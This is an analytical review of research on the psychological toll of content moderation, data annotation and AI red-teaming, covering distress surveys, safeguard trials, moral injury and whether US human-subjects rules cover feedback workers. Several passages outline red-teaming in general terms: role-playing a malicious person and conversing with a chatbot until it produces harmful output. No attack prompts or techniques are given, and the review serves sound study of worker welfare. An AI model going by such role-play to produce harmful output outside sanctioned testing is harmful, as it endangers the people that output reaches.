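Before this, the most often quoted figures came from an anonymous online survey led by Ruth Spence at Middlesex University and published in 2024 as *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Later accounts differ widely on its main result. One version is that 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and another, used by Gauthier and colleagues, is that 53% had clinical-level distress.

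The survey used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Scores run from 0 to 40. Of the 188 people who completed it:

- 6.9% scored in the healthy range
- 53.0% scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups
- 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression
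- 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range

The 93.1% figure includes everyone outside the healthy range, most of whom had low or mild distress. The correct figure for moderate to severe distress is 34.6%. The 53% figure is accurate, but it refers to general distress, and the CORE-10 does not diagnose PTSD or any other disorder.

Spence's team also asked how often people saw distressing material. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, those who saw it daily scored 3.35 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month. The researchers then added three workplace factors to the model. People who could talk to colleagues scored 3.8 points lower, people who heard how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower, and people who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher. With these factors included, the gap between daily and rare exposure shrank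 to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The paper takes this as evidence that a good working environment protects people from the material, and that may be right. But feeling guilty about taking breaks could be a symptom of distress, as the researchers suggest, and adjusting for it would then hide some of the harm that exposure does.

The bigger weakness is recruitment. Spence's team found people through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many moderators saw the survey and ignored it, and moderators traumatised by the work may have been keener to answer. Spence and DeMarco raise this problem and add that some respondents may never have been moderators.

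They therefore repeated the survey at a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied, which leaves much less room for self-selection. This time 24.4% were in the moderate-to-severe range and 24.4% were healthy. About a third (54 people) scored 13 or more. Even if every moderator who did not reply scored below 13, these 54 people would still be about 27% of the workforce.

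The lower rates may mean that the first survey attracted people in distress. But the company's moderators were also younger and newer to the job, and only 28.7% saw distressing material daily, compared with 40.8% in the first survey. Frequent exposure was again linked to greater distress, with daily viewers scoring about 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than people who saw such material less than monthly. Daily viewers also had more symptoms of secondary trauma.

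### Does the work cause the illness?

None of these studies measured people's mental health before they started the job. Some moderators may already have been depressed, or may have taken the work because they had few other options. The pandemic and low pay could also have made people ill. Gauthier and colleagues say their research does not show that moderation causes mental health problems.

Other gaps probably make the work look safer than it is. People who become ill are likely to leave, and a survey of current staff misses them. In Spence's first survey, longer-serving moderators were no more distressed than newer ones. They may have become used to the material, or the worst affected may have left. The Kenyan moderators whom Kanyanya diagnosed, by contrast, had already stopped the work and were suing over it. A study that followed people from their first day until after they left would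 avoid both problems.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause, but they measure effects only over minutes. McDonough and colleagues asked 202 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to moderate 32 images, most of them disturbing. Average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. Participants then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind, which happened almost ten times on average.

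It seems safe to conclude that disturbing material upsets people and that they later remember it without meaning to. In the surveys, people who see more of it also tend to be in a worse state, as would be expected if the harm builds up. It is still unknown how many workers develop a disorder because of it.

### From moderators to annotators

Data labellers were in the healthier group in the Seattle study, but Gauthier and colleagues admitted them only if they did not expect their material to be distressing. Only one of the 26 people in that group had seen anything at work that might count as traumatic. The study therefore compared people who worked with disturbing material with people who did not, so the group's better health is no reassurance about annotators whose job is to outline wounds.

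For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) asked 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025 whether they saw graphic content at work. Two thirds (89) did, including 60 who saw it every day and 25 who saw it every other day. These 89 workers were not paid noticeably more for it.

Of the 134 workers, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, so at least 53 did both, and some of the graphic content must have come from moderation. But moderation can't account for all of it, because 89 workers saw graphic content and at least 22 of them did no moderation.

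The sample is not representative. Wilson and colleagues sent the questionnaire through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective, and people who join a collective may have worse jobs than those who don't. The questionnaire also had only ten questions and did not measure anyone's health. The results show that frequent exposure is common in one group of data workers, in a country where a lot of this work is done.

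If annotators see the same things as moderators, they probably face similar risks, but the two jobs differ in ways that could affect those risks. Moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, whereas Sama's labellers had minutes for each passage. No study in this field has compared a quick look at many images with a long look at a few. Judging the material seems to matter less, because in laboratory experiments, people who made moderation decisions about disturbing images were not consistently worse off than people who only looked at them.

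Annotators may also have less support than moderators. Nearly all the Seattle moderators worked in a team, whereas a freelancer on a crowdwork platform may never meet a colleague. In the international study, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Non-disclosure agreements could make this worse by discouraging people from talking about their work. Moderators also know that removing a video spares other people from seeing it, while annotators may not know what their labels are for. Red-teamers often have to write harmful material as well as read it, which brings a separate risk of moral injury.

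### Which safeguards have measured effects?

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. McDonough and colleagues cite recent research that tested these filters. In one experiment, 309 people moderated disturbing images that were blurred, grey or unaltered, and the filters did not reduce anxiety, low mood or intrusive memories. In a second experiment, 365 people could choose how to view the images. They chose blurred images only about 15% of the time, and grey images about as often. Those who chose filtered images were no better off. People may imagine the missing details, and what they imagine could be as bad as the picture.

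Results from working moderators are slightly more encouraging. In one field trial, 76 moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and greyscale ones for the next two. Their positive mood improved with the greyscale images, but their negative mood did not change. Another 37 tried blurring, which they found frustrating, and their positive mood got worse. Adjustable blurring may work better than a fixed filter. In an experiment with crowdworkers, people who could control the blur with a slider were in a better mood afterwards than people who saw unblurred images, and other tests showed that interactive blurring need not reduce accuracy or speed. These mood effects were measured in the short term, and none of the trials followed people for long enough to show whether filters prevent PTSD.

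McDonough and colleagues tested advice that circulates among journalists to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Half of the 202 participants received this instruction and three reminders. They had as many intrusive memories as the others, and their anxiety and mood worsened just as much. Their memories were somewhat less vivid and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing. Participants who believed that imagining the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than those who didn't. Workers may therefore like a safeguard that doesn't help them, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge one.

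A university ethics committee approved this experiment. The crowdworkers gave consent, could withdraw, received a debriefing and contact details for support, and wrote down a happy memory at the end. They had these protections for 32 images, a number that the 60 Kenyans who see graphic content every day may well get through in a morning.

Some well-meant measures have backfired. When researchers showed experienced moderators cheerful pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks in a simulated task, the moderators' stress rose. Employers also offer training and counselling, but these have shown little benefit so far. Moderators who took a three-month resilience programme had about the same levels of burnout and secondary trauma before and after it. This result is hard to interpret because they might have got worse without the programme.

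Spence's earlier research found no significant link between using a company's wellbeing service and better mental health, and Spence and DeMarco say their second survey mostly replicated the earlier results. The people who use such a service are probably those who feel worst, so a service that helped them could still appear to have no effect. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence recommends trauma-informed care and education about trauma, on the grounds that they have helped in comparable professions. To find out whether they help here, an employer would have to offer them to some workers before others and compare the two groups.

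The support for daily limits is more indirect. Daily exposure was associated with greater distress in both Spence surveys, but this doesn't show where to set the limit. The Seattle and international moderators mostly worked less than about four hours a day, and within that range, those who worked fewer hours did not have fewer symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues call for trials of exposure limits, pacing, and changes to images and sound that make the material less vivid. Muting videos is one such change, so its benefit is still a reasonable guess.

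In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) advises dataset builders to rotate difficult tasks across a team, limit daily exposure and let annotators opt out. He bases this advice on twenty years of building Arabic datasets, including collections of hate speech, and does not report testing it. Rotation also means that more people see the material. If harm rises steadily with exposure, rotation would only spread the harm among more people, but if most of the harm comes from heavy exposure, rotation would reduce the total. Existing studies don't show which is true.

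## Does red-teaming carry different psychological risks?

Moderators and most annotators judge material that already exists, but red-teamers have to get an AI system to produce harmful material, which often means thinking like a person who would want it. Some researchers argue that this adds a kind of harm that studies of moderators miss. The argument is plausible, but very few people have studied red-teamers.

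### The argument from taking part

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that red-teaming carries different psychological risks. It describes red-teaming as a cycle. A red-teamer plays a malicious person, such as a white supremacist, and works out what harm that person could do with the model. The red-teamer then talks to the model until it produces harmful output, records the output and its severity, and starts again. The paper calls this "interactional labor" because the worker helps create the material through conversation.

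Red-teamers see much the same things as moderators when they read and record the output, so Pendse and colleagues expect similar symptoms. They add that playing the part, and succeeding at it, can change how people see themselves. They draw on the concept of moral injury, which the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues proposed in work on war veterans. Litz and colleagues define it to include guilt or shame about committing, failing to prevent or witnessing a wrong. Moderators witness wrongs, so they can suffer moral injury too. Pendse and colleagues therefore need evidence that taking part makes it more likely or more severe.

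An obvious objection to comparing red-teamers with soldiers is that killing a person is irreversible, whereas red-teamers type into a chatbot, with permission, to make it safer. Pendse and colleagues accept that red-teamers don't have to hurt anybody and know they are dealing with a machine, but answer the objection with research on veterans, slaughterhouse workers and people in virtual reality.

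Several studies found that US veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. This comparison separates the effect of committing violence from the effect of seeing it, so it supports the general idea that acting can hurt people more than watching. But the studies concern real deaths, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be when the act is a pretence.

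Slaughterhouse workers have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which researchers have linked to the killing. They are a useful comparison for red-teamers because the killing is a lawful, routine part of their job. However, the animals really die, and the work is dangerous and exhausting, which could make people depressed regardless of the killing.

The virtual-reality experiment addresses the objection most directly. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Mel Slater and colleagues repeated the study with a virtual woman as the learner. Participants knew she was not real but still showed stress, both physically and in their behaviour. Those who communicated with her only through text also showed physical signs of stress, though these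 were weaker than in participants who could see and hear her.

Knowing that nobody is getting hurt therefore does not fully protect people from stress while they do something that looks cruel. But a lot of red-teaming happens in text, where the effect was weaker. The virtual learner also appeared to suffer because of what participants did, whereas a chatbot usually doesn't appear to suffer when it writes a racist paragraph. Short-term stress, such as a racing heart during an experiment, is also very different from guilt that lasts for months.

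Actors may be a closer match, although Pendse and colleagues discuss them mainly for the safeguards they use. Actors know the part is fiction and have a good reason to play it, but some who played patients with depression or advancing cancer to help train medical students began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. Gillespie and colleagues suggest a parallel with undercover police, who can experience a "loss of self" when they regularly break rules for a good cause. But undercover officers may deceive real people for months, while a red-teamer can stop after an hour. Individual cases like the actors' also show only that such harm can happen, not how often.

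Some red-teaming may even be easier to bear than moderation, if lack of control is part of what makes disturbing material harmful. A red-teamer often chooses the topic and can steer away from it, while a moderator can't predict what the next post will contain.

### What red-teamers have reported

Much of the evidence for moral injury comes from one project. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with potentially harmful content and interviewed 22, between June and August 2023. They recruited moderators, data labellers and red-teamers, partly through technology companies and their vendors. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of those also moderated content or labelled data.

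One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there use language, and then share this with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Some red-teamers sent the model prompts from a prepared list instead of writing their own. One of them found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". That remark fits the moral-injury account well, because workers who use a prepared list still have to read the output but feel less responsible for it.

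The survey figures are less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average (3.46 out of 5), and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 on a seven-point scale). These averages cover all 67 respondents, not just red-teamers. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. People with more weekly exposure slept somewhat worse (r = 0.36), so shorter hours may have partly protected red-teamers so far, but several expected their workload to grow.

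Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD, citing a study by Zhang and colleagues and a newspaper article. But Zhang and colleagues reported sleep problems, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance for content workers in general, not for red-teamers separately. They also quote a survey respondent who described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money", but don't identify that person as a red-teamer.

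Zhang and colleagues later presented their findings to 14 content workers in two workshops. Of the eleven challenges, moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, so this is at most weak evidence against the theory. It mainly suggests that moderators, annotators and designers did not recognise moral injury in their own jobs, which is roughly what one would expect if it comes from taking part.

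The agreement between these papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three, and both Gillespie and colleagues and Pendse and colleagues rely on the 2023 interviews for their claim that red-teaming causes moral injury. The January 2024 Boston Globe article is a separate source. In it, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong described the "deep emotional toll" of their own red-teaming. They expected to keep remembering an image of a dead face, but a moderator could suffer the same harm from seeing such an image.

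In another independent study, *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, with an average age of 26, who worked in red-teaming or close to it. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said that workers "have to take responsibility" for their own mental health, and some felt they were adding to their colleagues' suffering.

The interviews also suggest that red-teamers can be strained by companies' resistance to their findings, apart from any strain caused by disturbing material. Findings are often unwelcome because companies bring in red-teamers just before a release, when fixing a serious fault is expensive. One man's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defending team win. Moral injury can follow from failing to prevent harm as well as from causing it, so a red-teamer who finds a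 dangerous fault and watches the company ignore it may have more to feel guilty about than one who wrote an offensive prompt.

### Anthropic's cheerful crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, reports that red-teamers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. In this early Anthropic project, 324 crowdworkers in the United States were asked to make a chatbot behave badly. They saw warnings about the content beforehand. Anthropic did not assign them particular topics and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk.

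The survey scores in the paper, however, come from a different task, reviewing transcripts of the attacks. Fifteen reviewers submitted 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid. The highest average was 1.73, for attentive. One reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

These low averages are reassuring about most of the responses, but they could hide a few bad experiences. If three responses had said "very ashamed" and the other 46 "not at all", the average would still be 0.24. The researchers also sent the survey by hand, in the same chat channel where they gave workers instructions. They removed names from the responses, but workers who wanted more tasks may still have hesitated to complain.

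Ganguli and colleagues considered reviewing transcripts riskier than attacking the model, the reverse of what Pendse and colleagues' argument would suggest. They therefore gave reviewers extra protection, including hourly pay, a preview that let them skip a transcript, and a channel for talking to colleagues and researchers. Most of the people who attacked the model were instead paid per set of five conversations, and the paper gives no well-being scores for them. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so some workers were willing to continue. The rest may have stopped because they were bored, busy or upset. If Anthropic had given both groups the same survey, it could have compared causing harmful output with only reading it, directly if imperfectly.

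### Red-teaming stereotypes about oneself

The most informative measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 people before and after they red-teamed a chatbot. All were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, whom many South Koreans look down on as less capable. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get the chatbot to express this prejudice.

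The recruitment notice warned that the study might involve offensive content about people's educational background. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who reported any symptoms of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, on a trauma questionnaire, and gave them information about counselling. The 20 participants consented before enrolling and again at the start of the session, after a researcher had explained the risks aloud. They could stop at any time and still receive the full $38. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task, participants did a breathing exercise and had an interview and a debriefing.

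| Scale | Change after the task | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' changes. It is not comparable with the figures from the Seattle study of moderators, which measured differences between groups. Kim and colleagues did not give effect sizes for the last two scales, but these can be calculated from the published test statistics.

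Distress and negative emotions clearly rose. The drop in esteem for one's group is much less certain, since it only just reached significance and the researchers ran about ten such tests. The contrast Kim and colleagues stress, between stable personal self-esteem and a worsened view of the group, could easily be due to chance. Personal self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of 20 people would usually miss a drop of that size.

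Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of disputing them. Another participant said hearing the AI felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because it had learned from society at large. Moderators may feel this less, since they can dismiss a hateful post as the opinion of whoever wrote it.

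Participants also benefited from the work. In the interviews, many said they were proud of exposing the chatbot's faults and felt they were protecting other people. They had thought of AI as something that helps them, and now felt able to question and test it. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a gain in agency, meaning people felt capable of acting on a technology that affects them.

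The researchers didn't use a scale to measure agency, though, and they had taught participants about the value of red-teaming just before the task. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is unlikely to explain all the answers, since one participant looked up academic papers to do the task better.

Participants often felt both proud and hurt. One woman said the responses made her sad about her own situation, but she was proud of completing the attack. Some participants felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them, but one man whose attempts all failed was still ashamed of trying to make it call him inferior. Another participant felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences of discrimination as her own. Her guilt is the closest thing in the study to moral injury, which none of the scales measured.

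The study had no control group, so it can't show whether people would have felt just as bad after 45 minutes of reading the same insults. The researchers also didn't repeat the scales later. They offered contact details for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress, but they had already screened out the applicants they considered most vulnerable. The same task could do more harm in a company that does no screening and asks people to repeat it every day.

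### Who should look for the harm?

The Korean screening survey asked applicants about the discomfort the stereotype had caused them, because the researchers wanted people with experience of it. It also checked for trauma symptoms, to exclude people the task might harm. These aims can conflict, because someone badly hurt by discrimination could be both unusually well qualified and unusually at risk.

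Some evidence suggests that members of stereotyped groups notice more harm than outsiders do. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Their own participants used memories of discrimination to decide what to ask, and several thought that outsiders could not have asked such probing questions. But the study included no outsiders, so it is unclear how much would be lost by using them instead. If little would be lost, the distress to group members would be hard to justify.

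Excluding the affected group also carries a risk, because developers may overlook the harms that this group suffers. The Belmont Report warns against choosing disadvantaged people for research because they are easy to recruit. Their knowledge is a better reason to choose them, particularly if their own group benefits, which depends on whether the developer fixes the problems they find.

Gillespie and colleagues worry that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. Companies may also rely too heavily on their few minority employees, who may not be able to refuse. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a varied team, but warned that repeatedly seeing insults about oneself could have long-term effects.

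Managers can also give the worst tasks to people for reasons unrelated to expertise. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a team that tested for AI-generated pornography. The team was mostly male at first, but men complained about the effects, and one who had resigned said the material had affected his sex life. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they saw as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, but the same could plausibly happen elsewhere, since people who complain least are the easiest to assign. Ren and colleagues also found red teams made up of interns and junior staff, who have little power to object.

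### Borrowed safeguards

Pendse and colleagues take most of their proposals from other professions and did not test them on red-teamers. Actors, for example, use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind after a performance. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks, log out of it at the end, and then discuss with colleagues how it felt to play the part. This would be a good proposal to test first because it addresses the specific risk of red-teaming. A trial could ask some red-teamers to follow the routine and others to stop work without it, then compare their guilt and distress over the following weeks.

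The idea of rotating people between projects comes from research on social workers, who can lose their compassion when every case is alike. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied projects for red-teamers so that they use more of their skills and feel they achieve something. This could ease a sense of futility, but it gives no break from disturbing material if a worker moves from hate speech to child abuse.

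War photographers and journalists learn to treat disturbing material like radiation. They write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and limit their exposure when these appear. Pendse and colleagues also pass on the journalists' advice to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen. This technique gave crowdworkers no clear protection in an experiment by McDonough and colleagues, so a safeguard's popularity in another profession is weak evidence that it works.

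The evidence for peer support is better, though still indirect. In Spence's survey, moderators who could talk to colleagues were less distressed, and a red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study valued group therapy because others had been through the same things. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former moderators to support red-teamers. They also note that non-disclosure agreements typically cover the faults red-teamers find but may not cover their feelings, so people at different companies might be able to support each other.

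Another suggestion is to present red-teaming as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of the people it would affect. Kim and colleagues' participants found a sense of mission helpful. But a company could also use this language to keep people in a job that is hurting them, and it would be a poor answer to someone who feels guilty because the company ignored their warnings.

Opt-outs cost little and are hard to object to. Anthropic let its crowdworkers avoid topics, and Kim and colleagues paid people in full if they stopped. Neither study compared people who had these options with people who did not. Automation would spare people from playing the attacker, but according to the ethics statement in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), people who review automated attacks face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers.

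### Safeguards for students in the PLACES project

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani et al., 2026) applied several of these measures on a larger scale. The team, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Over 12 weeks, 524 contributors submitted more than 26,000 examples of harmful images from AI image generators. The team encouraged students to draw on their own lives and surroundings to find harms that Western testers would miss.

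Before the work began, the organisers warned students that some images might be distressing and told them they could drop out without consequences. They advised students to work in short sessions, take frequent breaks and talk to each other and their supervisors. They also gave them a list of resources on trauma.

The project budgeted for a counsellor in Punjab but not at the other three sites, which had about 400 contributors in total. Roughly 39% of the students in Punjab used the service, or about 47 people if that share refers to all 120 contributors there.

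At the hacking conference DEF CON, by contrast, nobody used the on-call therapists, and organisers cited this as a sign that their red-teaming event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma, or because they don't realise they need one. The high uptake in Punjab is also ambiguous, since students may have wanted to talk about exams or family problems. Still, more than a third of them used a counsellor, which makes it hard to argue that the other sites did not need one.

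Rastogi and colleagues report no measurements of the students' well-being, so it is unknown whether the counsellor helped. A short questionnaire before and after the 12 weeks at all four sites would have given at least a rough indication.

Students may also have found it hard to use their right to drop out, because their supervisors were lecturers at their own universities and the Indian students had weekly quotas. A student upset by the images would have had to trust that quitting would not affect a lecturer's opinion of them.

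## When does the law treat a feedback worker as a human subject?

In the United States, the Common Rule protects feedback workers only when they are human subjects of research it covers. This requires that a federal agency conduct, fund or regulate the work, that the work count as research, and that the researchers obtain information about the worker. Most commercial feedback work falls outside the rule because no federal agency is involved. In university projects, it is often unclear whether the information is about the worker, and ethics boards disagree on how to decide.

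### Whose research the rule covers

*Protection of Human Subjects* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. Agencies can still adopt it, as AmeriCorps (2024), which runs federal volunteering programmes, did in October 2024, noting that it sometimes does research that would not be exempt.

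Strictly, whether the federal rule covers a study depends on the project, not the institution. A federal grant for cancer research does not by itself bring a university's privately funded chatbot study under the rule, so Kaushik and colleagues are slightly too broad when they write that the regulations apply to institutions that accept federal funds. The difference rarely matters in universities, since virtually all in the US apply the rule regardless of who funds the study, according to *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of crowdwork in language-processing research.

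In 2011 the federal government considered extending its human subjects rule to every study at an institution that receives government money, even a study paid for by a drug company (Ghose, *An Overhaul for Human Research*). The revised rule that took effect in 2018 does not include this proposal. If it did, an AI company with a single federal research grant might have to follow the rule in all its research on people.

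The Common Rule normally does not apply to a company that uses its own money to pay people to rank answers, however distressing the material. It therefore did not require an IRB to approve Sama's labelling work for OpenAI.

The rule covers some company work. A firm that takes a federal research grant must follow the rule for that project, and a firm that works with a university will usually have to deal with the university's IRB. The rule also covers federally supported research abroad, so a professor who spends a federal grant on annotators in Nairobi must follow it there unless the funding agency accepts Kenyan procedures that protect people at least as well.

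It is less certain whether the rule covers military work. The Department of Defense follows the rule, but "authorized operational activities" in support of defence or intelligence do not count as research, and each agency decides which activities those are. Red-teaming a chatbot for the army could plausibly be classed as either research or an operational activity.

The Common Rule also leaves more protective state laws in force. A 2002 Maryland statute requires all human subjects research in the state to follow the federal regulations, even if it has no federal funding. The statute otherwise keeps the federal rules, so a company in Baltimore could still say that it is improving a product rather than doing research, or that it learns nothing about its workers.

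### When feedback work counts as research

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development, testing and evaluation can all qualify. Because the definition depends on purpose, two teams can collect identical comparisons and have different obligations. A vendor that collects them to make one chatbot more polite is improving a product, while a team that collects them to learn how politeness training works in general is doing research. AI companies often collect comparisons for both purposes at once.

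The definition doesn't exclude research in industry settings, although Shmueli and colleagues write that it does, and it allows for research inside programmes that mainly provide a service. Anthropic was presumably contributing to generalizable knowledge when it published its early red-teaming study. Such work usually falls outside the rule because it is privately funded. In Maryland, where funding doesn't matter, a company that sets out to publish its findings would find it harder to argue that it was only improving a product.

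Publication is only evidence of a study's purpose, though. Shmueli and colleagues point out that a study designed to produce generalizable knowledge is research even if no journal accepts it.

In 2022 HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections to say when collecting data for AI would meet the definition. The members answered but could not agree on a concise background description of AI and machine learning.

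### About a worker, or merely from one

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" a researcher obtains information. A person can qualify in two ways. The researcher may get the information through an intervention or interaction with the person and then use, study or analyse it. Or the researcher may obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person, even without contact.

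Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject. Sending someone two chatbot answers and receiving their choice between them appears to count as interaction. An intervention is a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change made to the person or their surroundings for the research. Showing half the workers a different warning would be an intervention.

In some AI research, the workers are clearly human subjects. Kaushik ran a study in which one group of crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for $0.15 each. Another group tried to write questions that a language model would get wrong, and earned a further $0.15 for each success. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how the set-up affected how people worked. In another study, crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception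 varied with age and gender.

Labelling is harder to classify. Someone who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence interacts with a researcher, who uses the result, but the result is information about the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues therefore distinguish information about a worker from information that merely comes from a worker. They argue that the worker is not a human subject when researchers analyse only the second kind. The researchers may also hold information about the worker, such as payment details, but they don't analyse it to produce general knowledge.

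Ethics boards differ on whether a project must collect information about the participants themselves to involve human subjects. Whittier College's guidance says that interviews about "things, products, or policies" may not involve human subjects, and gives the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's guidance counts a project as human subjects research if the researchers interact with participants through surveys, observations or similar methods and will publish the data, regardless of whom the data are about. Loyola's publication condition also differs from the federal definition of research, which depends on the project's purpose.

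Both positions are easy to apply to nouns and verbs, but harder to apply to preference data. A worker who picks the better of two chatbot answers is giving an opinion. By Whittier's standard, the worker is probably not a subject, because that opinion resembles a view on the cafeteria menu. University of Washington guidance, quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Under that guidance, questions about what people think of something, or how they do it, usually concern the individual, while questions about unrelated facts do not.

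People disagree about which of two answers is better, partly because their values differ, so a worker's choice can reveal something about the worker. Developers train a reward model by treating that choice as evidence about the answers, which supports the view that the information comes from the worker but is not about them. This view becomes less convincing the more a task depends on the person doing it.

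Shmueli and colleagues make a similar argument about subjective labels in general. Labelling emotions might reveal a worker's mood or personality, and identifying hate speech might reveal their politics. Amazon Mechanical Turk also tells researchers how long each worker took, and some of them use this information.

Shmueli and colleagues say that whether crowdworkers are human subjects is "a gray area" in some cases. They warn that counting every crowdworker as a subject could have a "chilling effect" on universities and put them at a disadvantage to companies. Kaushik and colleagues cite Shmueli and colleagues' paper as suggesting that all crowdworkers are human subjects, which is a stronger position than the paper takes.

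Shmueli and colleagues are firmer about worker IDs, the fixed strings of letters and digits that identify people on Mechanical Turk. Amazon links each ID to an account with a name, email address and bank details, and a web search for an ID could once lead to the worker's signed product reviews. They conclude that an ID is identifiable private information and that any project that obtains one needs an initial review. If they are right, most studies on the platform would need that review, and the dispute over the word "about" would matter much less. But the rule treats information as identifiable only if the researcher can "readily" ascertain who the person is, and a researcher who has only the ID cannot see the Amazon account details. Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing the IDs with codes that nobody can trace back.

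None of these tests depends on how dangerous the work is. A person who annotates crime-scene photographs is not a human subject on a strict reading of "about", even though a volunteer who solves puzzles while researchers record the time is one.

### The symmetry argument

Kaushik and colleagues have a further reason for treating labellers as extra hands on the research team. They set it out most fully in a longer version of their paper, and it runs roughly as follows:

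1. If several people could do the same part of a project, its classification should depend on what the task involves and not on who does it.
2. Researchers sometimes do the same labelling as crowdworkers. One team hired crowdworkers to highlight the evidence for a label in a text, for example, while another team highlighted such evidence itself.
3. So either the researcher and the crowdworker are both team members, or they are both human subjects.
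4. A researcher who labels data is not a subject of their own study.
5. So the crowdworker is not a subject either.

Three considerations support the fourth step. Researchers who label data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. Their labels are also a tool for the research, like a measuring instrument, and not the evidence that the study analyses. Members of every research team exchange information that helps the project, and it would be absurd to treat every scientist in a hospital laboratory as a human subject for that reason.

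It would be absurd to count laboratory staff as human subjects, so some line is necessary, but more than one line would avoid that result. A regulator could, for example, exclude the research institution's employees and count everyone else who supplies data, though that rule would have its own problems.

The argument also leaves out who chose the task. A researcher who labels toxic comments chose the project, knows its purpose and can usually stop for the afternoon without losing pay, while a crowdworker may know little about the purpose and may need the money. Kaushik and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that an employee and a contractor who do identical work can have different entitlements, but say this doesn't change whether the activity is work or research.

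That seems to be the right reading of the regulation. Whether information is about someone does not depend on how badly that person needs the money, and poverty alone cannot make a worker a research subject. But Kaushik and colleagues also say that oversight exists partly because researchers can put people's interests at risk when interacting with them. The same task poses a greater risk to a person who can't afford to refuse it. The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged people, but only once they are subjects.

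Calling crowdworkers part of the team also gives them few of the usual benefits of being on one. Kaushik and colleagues want labour law and workplace safety rules to protect workers who are not subjects. But many crowdworkers are independent contractors, whom those rules mostly don't cover. The symmetry argument is therefore a good reason to improve labour protections for annotators, but it isn't evidence that those protections are adequate now.

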